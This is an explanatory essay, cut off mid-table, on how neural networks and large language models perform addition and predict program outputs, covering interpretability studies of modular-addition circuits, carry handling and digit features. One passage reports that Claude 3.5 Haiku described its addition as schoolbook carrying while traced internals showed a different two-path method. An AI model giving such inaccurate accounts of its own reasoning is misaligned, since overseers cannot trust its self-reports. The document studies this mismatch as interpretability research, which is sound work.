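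| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but some wrong answers score almost as high. With 113 candidates, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores puts it far below the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four other networks, which started from different random weights, used different sets of three or four frequencies.

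### Taking the network apart

The first evidence for this account came from the neurons' activations. The researchers found ten directions, two for each frequency, along which the activations closely followed the cosine or sine of w(a+b), which explained more than 90% of the variation in every case. A linear function of the one-hot input could explain none of the variation in these cosines and sines, because for any fixed a they average to zero over all values of b. The sum of the angles therefore counts as learned by the definition of Li and colleagues but, like the last digit of a sum, not as emergent.

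The interventions are stronger evidence. Nanda and colleagues measured how each one changed the network's loss, which is close to 0 when the network gives nearly all the probability to the right answer and 4.73 when it spreads the probability evenly over all 113 possible answers. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than an even guess. Removing everything except those directions halved the loss. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short trigonometric formulas, which raised the tiny loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. An account that named the wrong parts, or only some of the important ones, would be very unlikely to pass these tests.

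The same tools show what happened before accuracy on new pairs jumped. At many points in training, the researchers deleted the five frequencies from the scores and measured how much worse the network did on its training pairs. Up to epoch 1,400, the deletion did no harm because the network was relying on stored answers. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it did steadily more harm, although the intact network still got the training pairs right and most other pairs wrong. The angle procedure was gradually replacing memory, but accuracy on new pairs jumped only when weight decay removed the remaining stored answers. So for thousands of epochs, testing the network on new sums would not have revealed that the procedure was largely in place.

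*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise divides such a network into a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Nanda and colleagues suggest that storing answers takes more weight with each additional pair, while a general procedure needs the same amount for any number of pairs, so weight decay eventually favours the procedure. Their other runs mostly fit this explanation. Networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar restraint, and they generalised at once when trained on at least 60% of the pairs.

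A control experiment by Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, also suggests that memorising answers can be harder than learning to compute them. Their small transformer learned to add seven-digit binary numbers in under 50 epochs and was almost perfect on pairs it had not seen. They then replaced the answers with random digits, which the network could only memorise. After 1,000 epochs, it got only 87.8% of its training examples right.

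Maltoni and Ferrara object to calling what Nanda's network learned an algorithm without qualification. They argue that it is a numerical approximation stored in the weights, and that it doesn't carry over to another modulus as the written equations would. They are right, but this limits which inputs the procedure works for and doesn't make it a set of heuristics, since the network has a method that covers every pair of numbers for addition modulo 113.

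### Two procedures, the same answers

Nanda and colleagues trained networks with weight decay and found variations of the angle procedure in every one that generalised. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a wider range of networks to add modulo 59 and found that many of them used a different procedure. They call the angle procedure the Clock and the main alternative the Pizza.

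A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average is the midpoint between them. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the midpoint lies in the direction 231.4°, half of 462.9°. The midpoint for 4 + 5, which has the same sum, lies in the same direction, and the one for 1 + 1, which also makes 2, lies exactly opposite. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on a single line through the centre, and the regions closest to each line form two opposite slices of the pizza. The network only has to find out which slices the midpoint is in, and it can do this with absolute values, which are easy for its neurons to compute. The resulting score for a candidate c is

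|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre. That distance is 0.90 for 4 + 5 but 0.22 for 3 + 6, because the points for 3 and 6 are nearly opposite each other. A Pizza network with one circle therefore scores the right answer four times as high for 4 + 5, while a Clock network scores it equally in both cases. When two points are exactly opposite, as 1 and 7 are on a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint is the centre and a Pizza network with one circle cannot find the answer. Several circles with different frequencies make up for this, because points opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%.

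They found this procedure in a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value, which kept attention from multiplying one input by the other, as the Clock requires. When they isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. A standard transformer matched the Clock. They then trained networks at many levels between constant and standard attention. As the share of standard attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

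Both kinds of network give the right answer for all 3,481 pairs, so perfect accuracy does not show which procedure a network uses, even in a task this small. A probe that found numbers arranged on a circle would not show this either, because both kinds arrange them that way. The two kinds do differ in the scores they give to possible answers and in the mistakes they make when researchers damage them.

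The guess may be right less than half the time. By the researchers' strict measure, only about a third of the one-layer networks in these experiments arranged their numbers in circles, and 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers did. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later analysis.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders on division by several others. In one Pizza network, for example, a neuron responds to roughly every fourth number. Neurons with other spacings respond to other sets, and only the right answer belongs to all of these sets. On this view, whether Clock and Pizza count as different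 procedures depends on how much detail the description includes, which is a problem for circuit explanations in general.

### Columns and carries

Modular addition has no columns, so experiments on it don't show whether a transformer can learn to carry. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained six two-layer networks to add numbers of up to three digits whose sum was below 1,000. Each digit was one token, and the network produced all three digits of the answer in a single forward pass. All six reached perfect accuracy.

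In the first layer, attention brings together the digits of each column, and the activations form separate groups for columns that add up to less than 10 and columns that reach 10, with 9 as a special case. In the second layer, attention passes information from each column to the one on its left, and the last group of neurons adds the carried 1. When Kruthoff switched off this last group, the networks still got 89–99% of the digits right where no carry was due, but at most 14% where one was. Adding 1 by hand corrected nearly all of these errors. Without these neurons, the networks came close to following the rule of never carrying, which GPT-3's scores on short sums ruled out for that model.

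Switching off the most important attention head in the second layer instead made the networks add a 1 to about half of the digits that needed none, while every carry that was due still happened. This suggests that one component determines where to carry and another does the carrying. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar division in a network for two-digit sums whose training penalised unnecessary attention: the first layer looks up the matching digits and the second works out the carry. Its evidence is attention patterns, which show where information goes but not what the network does with it.

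Three columns allow only short chains of carries. In 55555 + 44445, the units add up to 10 and every other column to 9, so the carry from the units passes through all the other columns. By the author's calculation, only about one random five-digit problem in 22,000 contains such a chain, so a network can fail on all of them and still score above 99.99%. A one-layer network from earlier work by Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez had about 99% accuracy and failed when a carry had to pass through three or more columns.

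In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) set out to build a network without such gaps. They required that its circuits be understood, that it pass tests on every known type of difficult case, and that it make at most one mistake in a million sums. A network with two layers met these requirements. It writes the answer from left to right, so it must compute whether a carry will reach the far left before it writes the first digit. It sorts the columns into three classes. Columns that add up to 10 or more always carry, those that add up to 9 carry only if they receive a carry, and those that add up to 8 or less never carry. Then, working from the right, it determines whether each column that adds up to 9 will carry. This step resolves the cases around 9 and 10 that cause errors in GPT-5 and the other models that Bie and colleagues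 tested.

Training covered far less than 1% of the ten billion possible problems, so the network can't have stored the answers. Quirke and colleagues found the same sub-tasks in seven networks, for numbers of five, six or ten digits. They located the sub-tasks by switching off individual components, after two earlier hypotheses about the procedure had failed. Their account of how the network resolves the chain of carries is less complete. They "posit" that this step happens in the neurons between the attention layers.

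Quirke and colleagues then copied a verified network into a larger, untrained one and trained the result on both addition and subtraction. In one example, addition still used 42 of the 48 copied components, and subtraction used 40 of them when the answer was positive and 29 when it was negative. Many of the components were now used for both operations. The combined networks made at most about one mistake in 100,000, but Quirke and colleagues don't call them verified because they don't fully understand how the networks subtract.

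Even these procedures work only on numbers of a certain length. Networks that Kruthoff trained on three-digit sums got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right, although adding 100 six-digit examples to the training data made them almost perfect. Midway through training, the networks had the parts needed for carrying, but they then lost some of their ability to use them on longer numbers. Multiplication is harder still. As *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) points out, its carries can be much larger than 1 and affect several columns, and in earlier experiments small transformers learned to handle them last.

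### From small networks to language models

These experiments show that a transformer can learn from examples a procedure that works for every input of a stated kind, or for so many that no one has found a systematic gap. But it doesn't follow that language models add in the same way. The small networks had nothing else to learn, and each number or digit was a single token. Nanda and colleagues repeated the same pairs thousands of times, and Quirke and colleagues added long carries to their training data. Text from the web contains mostly common sums, and a model trained on it can reduce its error more by learning other things than by learning to handle rare carries. If changing the share of attention is enough to replace the Clock with the Pizza, differences this large could easily lead to another procedure, or to a collection of heuristics.

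The first attempts to find the same mechanisms in language models gave mixed results. Kruthoff examined three models with 7 billion weights and found attention patterns and groupings of carries like those in the small networks, but calls this evidence only suggestive. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes how pretrained models also represent numbers partly in periodic form. But earlier work cited in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* found that pretrained models do arithmetic with heuristics tied to ranges of numbers, and found no circuit dedicated to carrying.

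## How large language models add

Researchers have used the same tools on pretrained language models, but the results are less complete than for the small networks. Several groups have examined the same few open models, mainly GPT-J and the Llama 3 family, on sums of two or three digits. One group describes its findings as a bag of heuristics, another as waves, a third as a rotating helix and a fourth as separate circuits for each digit. These descriptions overlap more than they appear to, but they don't establish whether the models have a general method of adding.

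### Finding the components that matter

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the base models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They gave the models addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =", without solved examples. Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, so it has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

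To find out which components matter, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and stored its activations. Then they ran it on 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activations with the stored ones. If that component matters, the model should become less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38. They repeated this for every component at every token to map the circuit.

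In Llama 3 8B, neurons in the first layer add information about each number at that number's own position. A few attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention mechanism) then copy this information to the equals sign, where the model has to produce its answer. Three of these heads are used for all four arithmetic operations. One copies the first number, one the operator and one the second number. Neurons in the second half of the network then compute the answer from this information. A linear probe could extract the answer at the equals sign only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

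The researchers checked the circuit by replacing every component outside it with its average activation over all the problems. The circuit alone kept 96% of the model's score for the right answer, averaged over the four operations. Multiplication was lowest, at 90%, even though its circuit had 20 attention heads and six were enough for each of the other operations. These percentages measure how strongly the model favours the right answer on problems it normally gets right, not the share of all problems the circuit solves.

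### What the neurons respond to

Only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were necessary. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how active each one was for every pair of numbers and checked which answers' scores it raised. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180. On 226 − 68 it slightly raises the score of 158, and so do several other neurons with different patterns. The researchers sorted the patterns into five types.

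| Type of heuristic | When the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers, or the answer, lies in an interval such as 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | One of the numbers, or the answer, leaves a particular remainder, for example because it is even |
| Digit pattern | One of the numbers, or the answer, has certain digits in certain places, such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units |
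| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same |
| Several results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) |

An automatic procedure assigned a neuron to a heuristic if at least 60% of the problems that activated it most matched that heuristic. The procedure classified 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation. This alone would be weak evidence, because the threshold is lenient and the procedure could choose from hundreds of ranges and remainders.

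The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it should apply to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems usually fell less. They also selected neurons for each problem, using only its numbers and answer to decide which heuristics should apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it far less. So the labels do predict which neurons the model needs for a given problem.

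Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". Each neuron contributes to many different problems, so the circuit isn't a table of complete sums, but the researchers found no single procedure organising the neurons. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of some answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B gets wrong with 50 it gets right. The ones it gets wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, but these neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less. The errors therefore seem to come from rules that are too weak or that fail to apply when they should, rather than from a shortage of rules.

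The heuristics also don't seem to replace anything. Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, and Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of neurons in every copy they examined, starting from the earliest one that was good at arithmetic. The finished model's heuristics appeared gradually. In the network Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, by contrast, a general procedure replaced stored answers.

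The neuron plots cannot show how the network determines that a heuristic applies. Whether the answer is even depends on both numbers, so for a neuron to be active whenever the answer is even, some part of the network must already have combined the two. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types of heuristic by eye and that models with a separate token for each digit may work differently.

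### Adding with waves

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examines GPT-2-XL, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. The researchers trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, in phrasings such as "Put together 15 and 93." It was 99.7% accurate on sums held out of this training.

A model's last step turns the activations of its final layer into a score for every token. Zhou and colleagues applied this step to earlier layers to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, its answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, and later layers corrected it. They then looked at each layer's contribution for 15 + 93. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of numbers that have the same remainder as 108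 when divided by a number such as 2 or 10. The neurons in layer 33 favoured even numbers, and those in layer 45 favoured numbers that end in 8.

Fourier analysis breaks such a pattern of scores down into waves. A wave with a period of 2 can peak at every even number, and one with a period of 10 can peak at every number ending in 8. A wave with a period of 520, the size of the range the researchers analysed, has a single broad peak. The model's scores consisted mostly of long waves and of short waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the sum of the five largest waves was highest at 108. The longest waves only had to peak near 108, because the short waves distinguished it from neighbouring numbers.

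To test whether the model depends on these waves, the researchers removed either the long ones or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the output of the attention mechanism, the neurons, or both. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

| Waves removed | From attention | From neurons | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

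The neurons thus mostly determine how large the answer is, and attention does more to determine its last digit. Without the neurons' long waves, the model's answers had the right last digit but were off by 10, 50 or 100, while removing attention's short waves led to errors of less than 6. These different errors show that the two parts of the computation are largely separate.

The model apparently acquired the short waves from ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights, it reached only 94.4% accuracy, showed no short waves, and was often off by one. The smallest version of GPT-2 reached 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it the pretrained model's vectors for number tokens and kept those fixed. The number representations that a model learns from text, before any training on addition, are therefore useful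 for adding. The experiments also show that a network trained on a single task can differ internally from one trained on many, which the theorems of Zhang and colleagues only made plausible.

GPT-J and another open model, Phi-2, showed similar waves without further training when the prompt included four solved examples. Of GPT-J's wrong answers, 93% were off by a multiple of 10. Outsiders cannot inspect the activations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but all of their wrong answers were also off by a multiple of 10. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these two models use waves too. The errors alone are weak evidence for this, because a model that added column by column and forgot a carry would also be off by 10 or 100.

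### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argue that language models use a version of the Clock, the angle procedure that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could approximate a model's activations for a number a as a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The value of a places the numbers along a straight line, and each cosine and sine pair places them around a circle, with a full turn every T numbers. The line and any one of the four circles together form a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

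Adding two numbers then means adding their positions on the line and their turns around each circle, as shown below for 36 + 59.

| Circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0 | 1/2 turn | 1/2 turn | It is odd |
| T = 5 | 1/5 turn | 4/5 turn | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 6/10 turn | 9/10 turn | 5/10 turn | It ends in 5 |
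| T = 100 | 36/100 turn | 59/100 turn | 95/100 turn | It ends in 95 |

The largest circle alone would give the last two digits if the model represented positions exactly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so the other circles help to rule out near misses, as in the small networks. Similarly, Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that a model wouldn't just add along the line, since its representation of the line is noisy. They compare the circles to decimal digits, which let people add more accurately than they could with a slide rule.

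To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a model on one problem, inserted the helix for a different first number, and measured how much the score of the right answer to the changed problem rose. In GPT-J, at the best layer, inserting the model's own activations for the new number raised this score by 8.34, and inserting the helix raised it by 7.21. A standard statistical summary of the activations, with the same number of dimensions as the helix, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect. Deleting the helix from the activations hurt the model's performance about as much as deleting everything it had stored about the number.

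The helix works nearly as well for subtracting 23 as for addition, but it explains less on some other tasks. On multiplying by 1.5, it achieved only 5.16 of a possible 7.86. When GPT-J had to solve x − a = 0, which only requires repeating a, the helix achieved 4.56 of 6.70, slightly less than the statistical summary. The model evidently stores more about a number than its place on the helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J adds. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the final position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the score of the right answer. The researchers then replaced the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons with formulas built from the same four periods, and set all other neurons to their averages. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had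 with the real inputs to those neurons. This is a good result for a model of this size, but Nanda and colleagues' network lost no accuracy when they replaced most of its neurons with formulas.

The most important step, in which layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one, remains unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use the trigonometric identities of the Clock, but they couldn't isolate this computation. The helix for the sum doesn't prove that the model uses the Clock, because a model that found 95 in some other way, and then represented it as it represents other numbers, would also have a helix for 95. The Pizza networks of Zhong and colleagues place numbers on circles without using the Clock, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods that a language model combines. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, the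 helix for the sum had less effect on the answer than in the other two.

### One digit at a time

A model that places numbers on a circle with ten positions in effect represents their last digit. Other researchers have found signs that models also represent the remaining digits separately. *Modular Arithmetic* describes an experiment by Amit Levy and Mor Geva in which probes could not recover a number's exact value from a model's activations but could recover each of its digits, even in models that have a single token for the whole number. Llama 3 8B's mistakes fit this finding. When it compared two numbers that differed in only one digit, it chose the wrong one as larger in 8% of cases if that was the hundreds digit, 6% if it was the units digit and 3% if it was the tens digit. A model that compared positions on a number line should make the fewest mistakes when the hundreds digit differs.

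*Modular Arithmetic* tests whether models also calculate digit by digit. Baeumel and her co-workers looked for neurons whose activity depends on one column of a three-digit sum, such as those that respond similarly whenever the units digits are 7 and 1. They then ran a model on 347 + 231, which is 578, and replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512, which is 773. If the model processes the columns independently, it should answer 573, taking only the last digit from the second answer.

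In Llama 3 8B, such interventions changed the answer exactly as intended in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion version, they did so in only 15% to 34%. Where other answers also became more likely, their probability mostly rose much less than that of the intended one. The columns are therefore separate to a considerable extent. However, the groups of neurons are very large. In Llama 3 8B, the group for a single digit contains 60% of a layer's neurons on average. The experiment therefore provides much less information about individual neurons than that of Nikankin and colleagues, who needed about 1.5%.

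These problems contained no carries. In another experiment, the researchers took the units neurons' activations from 347 + 415, where the units add up to 12, and inserted them into 347 + 231. If the units neurons also passed on the carry, the answer should have changed from 578 to 582. Instead, the probability of 572 rose most. The model seems to handle carries somewhere else, and *Modular Arithmetic* doesn't establish where. This result fits the earlier failure to find a circuit dedicated to carrying, although it would also be expected if the tens neurons estimated the carry from the numbers themselves.

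How a model adds also depends on how long the numbers are and how its tokeniser splits them. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found an abrupt change at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones. Google's Gemma 2 9B has a separate token for each digit, so it writes the hundreds digit first and can compute the others in later forward passes. For the model's first pass on a three-digit sum, *Modular Arithmetic* reports a large circuit for the hundreds digit, one for the tens digit that is large only in layers 28 to 31, and none for the units digit.

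The researchers suggest that the model uses the tens only to determine whether they produce a carry. Some of them had earlier found that models look only one digit ahead for carries. That isn't enough for sums like 347 + 255, where the tens add up to 9 and the carry starts in the units. The small network of Quirke and colleagues could handle such sums.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The most detailed account of how a model does a single sum concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. As *Modular Arithmetic* notes, Jack Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers found that the model estimates the size of the answer along one path and determines the last digit along another. They extracted "features", which are recurring patterns of activation that often have a recognisable meaning, rather than looking at single neurons, and traced how strongly each feature influences the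 next.

For 36 + 59, one path works with approximate values. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a table, giving 5 as the last digit of the sum. Together, the paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. The tens digits alone would add up to 8, but the model gets 9 in the tens place without a separate step for the carry.

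When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but the researchers had traced how the model answered the same question and found the same two paths as before. They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two abilities. It learned to add because adding correctly reduced its errors in training, and it learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, so its explanation doesn't have to match how it adds.

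The mismatch is only partial. The model does combine 6 and 9 as someone adding in columns would, and people who know the single-digit sums by heart often can't say how they recall them. This is one example from one model, so it doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong, but it does mean that a model's description of carrying the one is no evidence that it did so.

In the same experiment, the feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that don't mention addition, which is stronger evidence for generality than the sum itself. In a table of astronomical measurements that each lasted about 39 minutes, it was active where a measurement had begun at minute 6 and the next number should be 45. In a list of references, it was active where the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers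 replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The model can thus use a narrow rule about last digits in many contexts, because it can detect when a situation calls for addition.

The model could also use a sum without stating it. Given a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3, it correctly produced 27. The features for 4 + 5 would normally make it answer 9, but features that respond to the form of the whole expression led it to multiply 9 by 3 instead. The researchers consider this explanation only suggestive. If it is right, the network holds an intermediate result that it needs but doesn't write down, the kind of state Li and colleagues' definition is meant to identify.

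### Can a set of heuristics be an internal model?

Neither of Claude's two paths can add on its own, but together they could, in principle, add perfectly over a limited range of numbers. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the last digit is always correct and the estimate is always less than 5 away from the right answer, the right answer is the number closest to the estimate with that last digit. A network that met both conditions for every pair of numbers below 100 would have an algorithm for that range, even if each part looked like a rule of thumb. Whether a set of heuristics amounts to an algorithm therefore depends partly on whether it covers every case.

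GPT-J gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, while Llama 3.1 8B gets 98% right. All the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested do worse when the numbers are larger. This is some evidence against the claim that they simply rotate a helix, because rotating it by 59 steps takes no more layers than rotating it by 5. Heuristics would explain the drop in accuracy better, since large numbers are rarer in text, but a less precise representation of large numbers could have the same effect.

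Still, an internal model doesn't have to be perfect, and there is a good case that these networks have one. Li and colleagues' definition doesn't require an elegant way of computing the state, as the Othello network shows. The last digit of a sum passes their test for a learned quantity, and intervening on the activations changed last digits in the experiments on waves, digit circuits and Claude's features. The last digit is visible in the answer, but the intermediate result 9 in (4 + 5) * 3 isn't visible in the answer 27. The models also use much the same representation of numbers for addition and subtraction, and the same feature for 6 + 9 in tables and in references. One wouldn't expect this from rules tied to particular questions.

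On Mitchell's stricter standard, the answer is no, or not yet. She asks for a compressed model, and these circuits don't compress much. Nikankin and colleagues found 3,200 neurons important for addition in Llama 3 8B, and they tested the model on numbers from 0 to 300, which form 90,601 ordered pairs. That works out to about one neuron for every 28 problems, though each neuron contributes to far more than 28. Column addition needs only a table of 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. Claude's method doesn't extend to numbers of any length either. To find a 20-digit sum by combining an estimate with the last digit, a model would have to estimate the answer to within 5 units, so it needs another method for long numbers.

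Addition and subtraction are also less connected inside the models than they are in arithmetic. In *Modular Arithmetic*, only 9% to 20% of the top 100 neurons for a given digit were the same for both operations. Llama 3 8B seems to represent numbers the same way for both, but to add and subtract them by largely separate means. The evidence supports the claim that such a model has an internal model of small numbers in the weak sense and processes them with a patchwork of methods, but not that it has learned addition as a rule it could extend to numbers of any length.

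### One computation or two?

The helix and the heuristics may be two descriptions of the same mechanism. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia, both found that neurons in the second half of the network do most of the computation at the final position, and both needed only 1% to 2% of those neurons. Many of the heuristics also look like what one would expect of neurons that take their input from a helix. A neuron that depends on the circle for T = 2 would be active for even answers, one that depends on the circle for T = 10 for answers with a certain last digit, and one that depends on the line or the largest circle for a range of answers. If so, the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found explains why single neurons behave as Nikankin and colleagues recorded.

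In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and her co-workers suggest a similar reconciliation for digits, in which heuristic neurons may be parts of the digit circuits rather than an alternative to them. In a small, informal check, a neuron that responds to even answers belonged to the units circuit, and one that responds to answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit.

These findings may not fit together so neatly. Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons that respond to remainders on division by 3, 7, 11 and 13, none of which is a period of the helix, and neurons that respond to pairs of identical numbers. They regard the waves that Zhou and colleagues found as one part of a larger mechanism. The helix formulas left about a quarter of GPT-J's performance unexplained even for the neurons they described, so the model may also use other kinds of rules. A general description can also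 fit a collection of special cases fairly well even if the network doesn't work that way. The models may store numbers as a helix but add them using many memorised combinations, such as 6 + 9.

The experiments so far don't separate these possibilities. Switching off the neurons for one range of answers damages answers in that range, as the heuristic account predicts, but the same would happen if those neurons performed one part of a rotation. The missing evidence is about layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J, where the helix of the sum first appears. If trigonometric formulas could replace the neurons there without changing the answers, including the wrong ones, the helix account would be right about the computation as well as the representation. If the replacement needed a separate entry for each combination of digits or ranges, the heuristic account would be right about the computation.

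*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem. It swaps activations between problems, much as earlier studies did, and finds that changing one of the numbers affects the answer in the early to middle layers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether a model uses the same neurons when a sum appears in symbols, in words and in code. This matters for both accounts because if a model had separate heuristics for "36 + 59", for the same sum in words and for a line of a program, its knowledge of addition would be much narrower than its shared representation of numbers suggests.

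## Predicting what a program will output

Programs are a good test of whether a model keeps track of a changing state, because the programming language defines exactly what each line does to the program's variables. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, tested a Google language model on short Python programs much like this one:

```
def f(x):
    count = 2
    while count > 0:
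        count = count - 1
        x = x * 2
    return x

output = f(8)
```

The variable x starts at 8. The loop runs twice and doubles x each time, so the output is 32.

A language model can arrive at 32 in three ways, and people describe all of them as running code. In direct prediction, it reads the program and writes the answer immediately. The network has to do nearly all the computation in the forward pass that produces the first token of the answer, so any information it has about x and count along the way must be in its activations. In tracing, the model first writes out the variables' values after each line, and later forward passes read them back from the text. The model can also send the program to a real Python interpreter and copy the result.

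When a model uses an interpreter, the program runs outside the network. A correct answer then shows that the model can call the tool when it is needed and copy a number, and perhaps that it can write the program. It doesn't show that the network could have executed the program itself. The same is true of the long sums that Gemini 2.5 Pro computed with code. Direct prediction is the closest test of an internal model of the program's state, while tracing tests whether the network can work out what a single line does. Published scores don't always separate these two, because many recent models reason in text before they answer.

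### Writing programs without predicting their output

In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) tested Google models with up to 137 billion weights on 974 short programming tasks, such as checking whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Web pages with code made up less than 1% of the models' training text, but the largest model could solve 59.6% of the tasks when given a description, three tests and a few solved examples.

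For each task, the researchers then gave this model the correct program and an input, and asked it for the output. They also varied the rest of the prompt and sometimes left the program out.

| Prompt contains | One output right | Two outputs right |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 16.4% | 8.6% |
| Description of the task | 17.6% | 8.4% |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | 27.2% | 10.2% |
| Program and examples | 28.8% | 11.6% |
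| Program, description and examples | 24.6% | 9.8% |

The model predicted the output no better from the program than from a one-sentence description, even though only the program completely determines the output. Adding the program to the examples raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Austin and colleagues conclude that the model wasn't really executing the code it was given.

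The second column supports this conclusion. A model that can execute a program for one input can usually execute it for another, so requiring two correct outputs should hardly lower its score. When the prompt contained only the program, this requirement lowered the score by almost half. Many of the single correct answers were probably guesses, which are easy to get right when a function returns only True or False.

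The comparison with 59.6% exaggerates the contrast, because a programming task counted as solved if any of 80 attempts passed the tests, while the model had one attempt at predicting each output. In a separate experiment on 50 of the tasks, the model had one attempt at writing each program and solved 30%.

### Writing down every step

Nye and colleagues suspected that the single forward pass was part of the problem. They had the same 137-billion-weight model write a trace that alternates between the next line Python executes and the values of the local variables. For the program above, the trace would contain the following steps after the function call.

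| Line executed | x afterwards | count afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| count = 2 | 8 | 2 |
| while count > 0 (true) | 8 | 2 |
| count = count - 1 | 8 | 1 |
| x = x * 2 | 16 | 1 |
| while count > 0 (true) | 16 | 1 |
| count = count - 1 | 16 | 0 |
| x = x * 2 | 32 | 0 |
| while count > 0 (false) | 32 | 0 |
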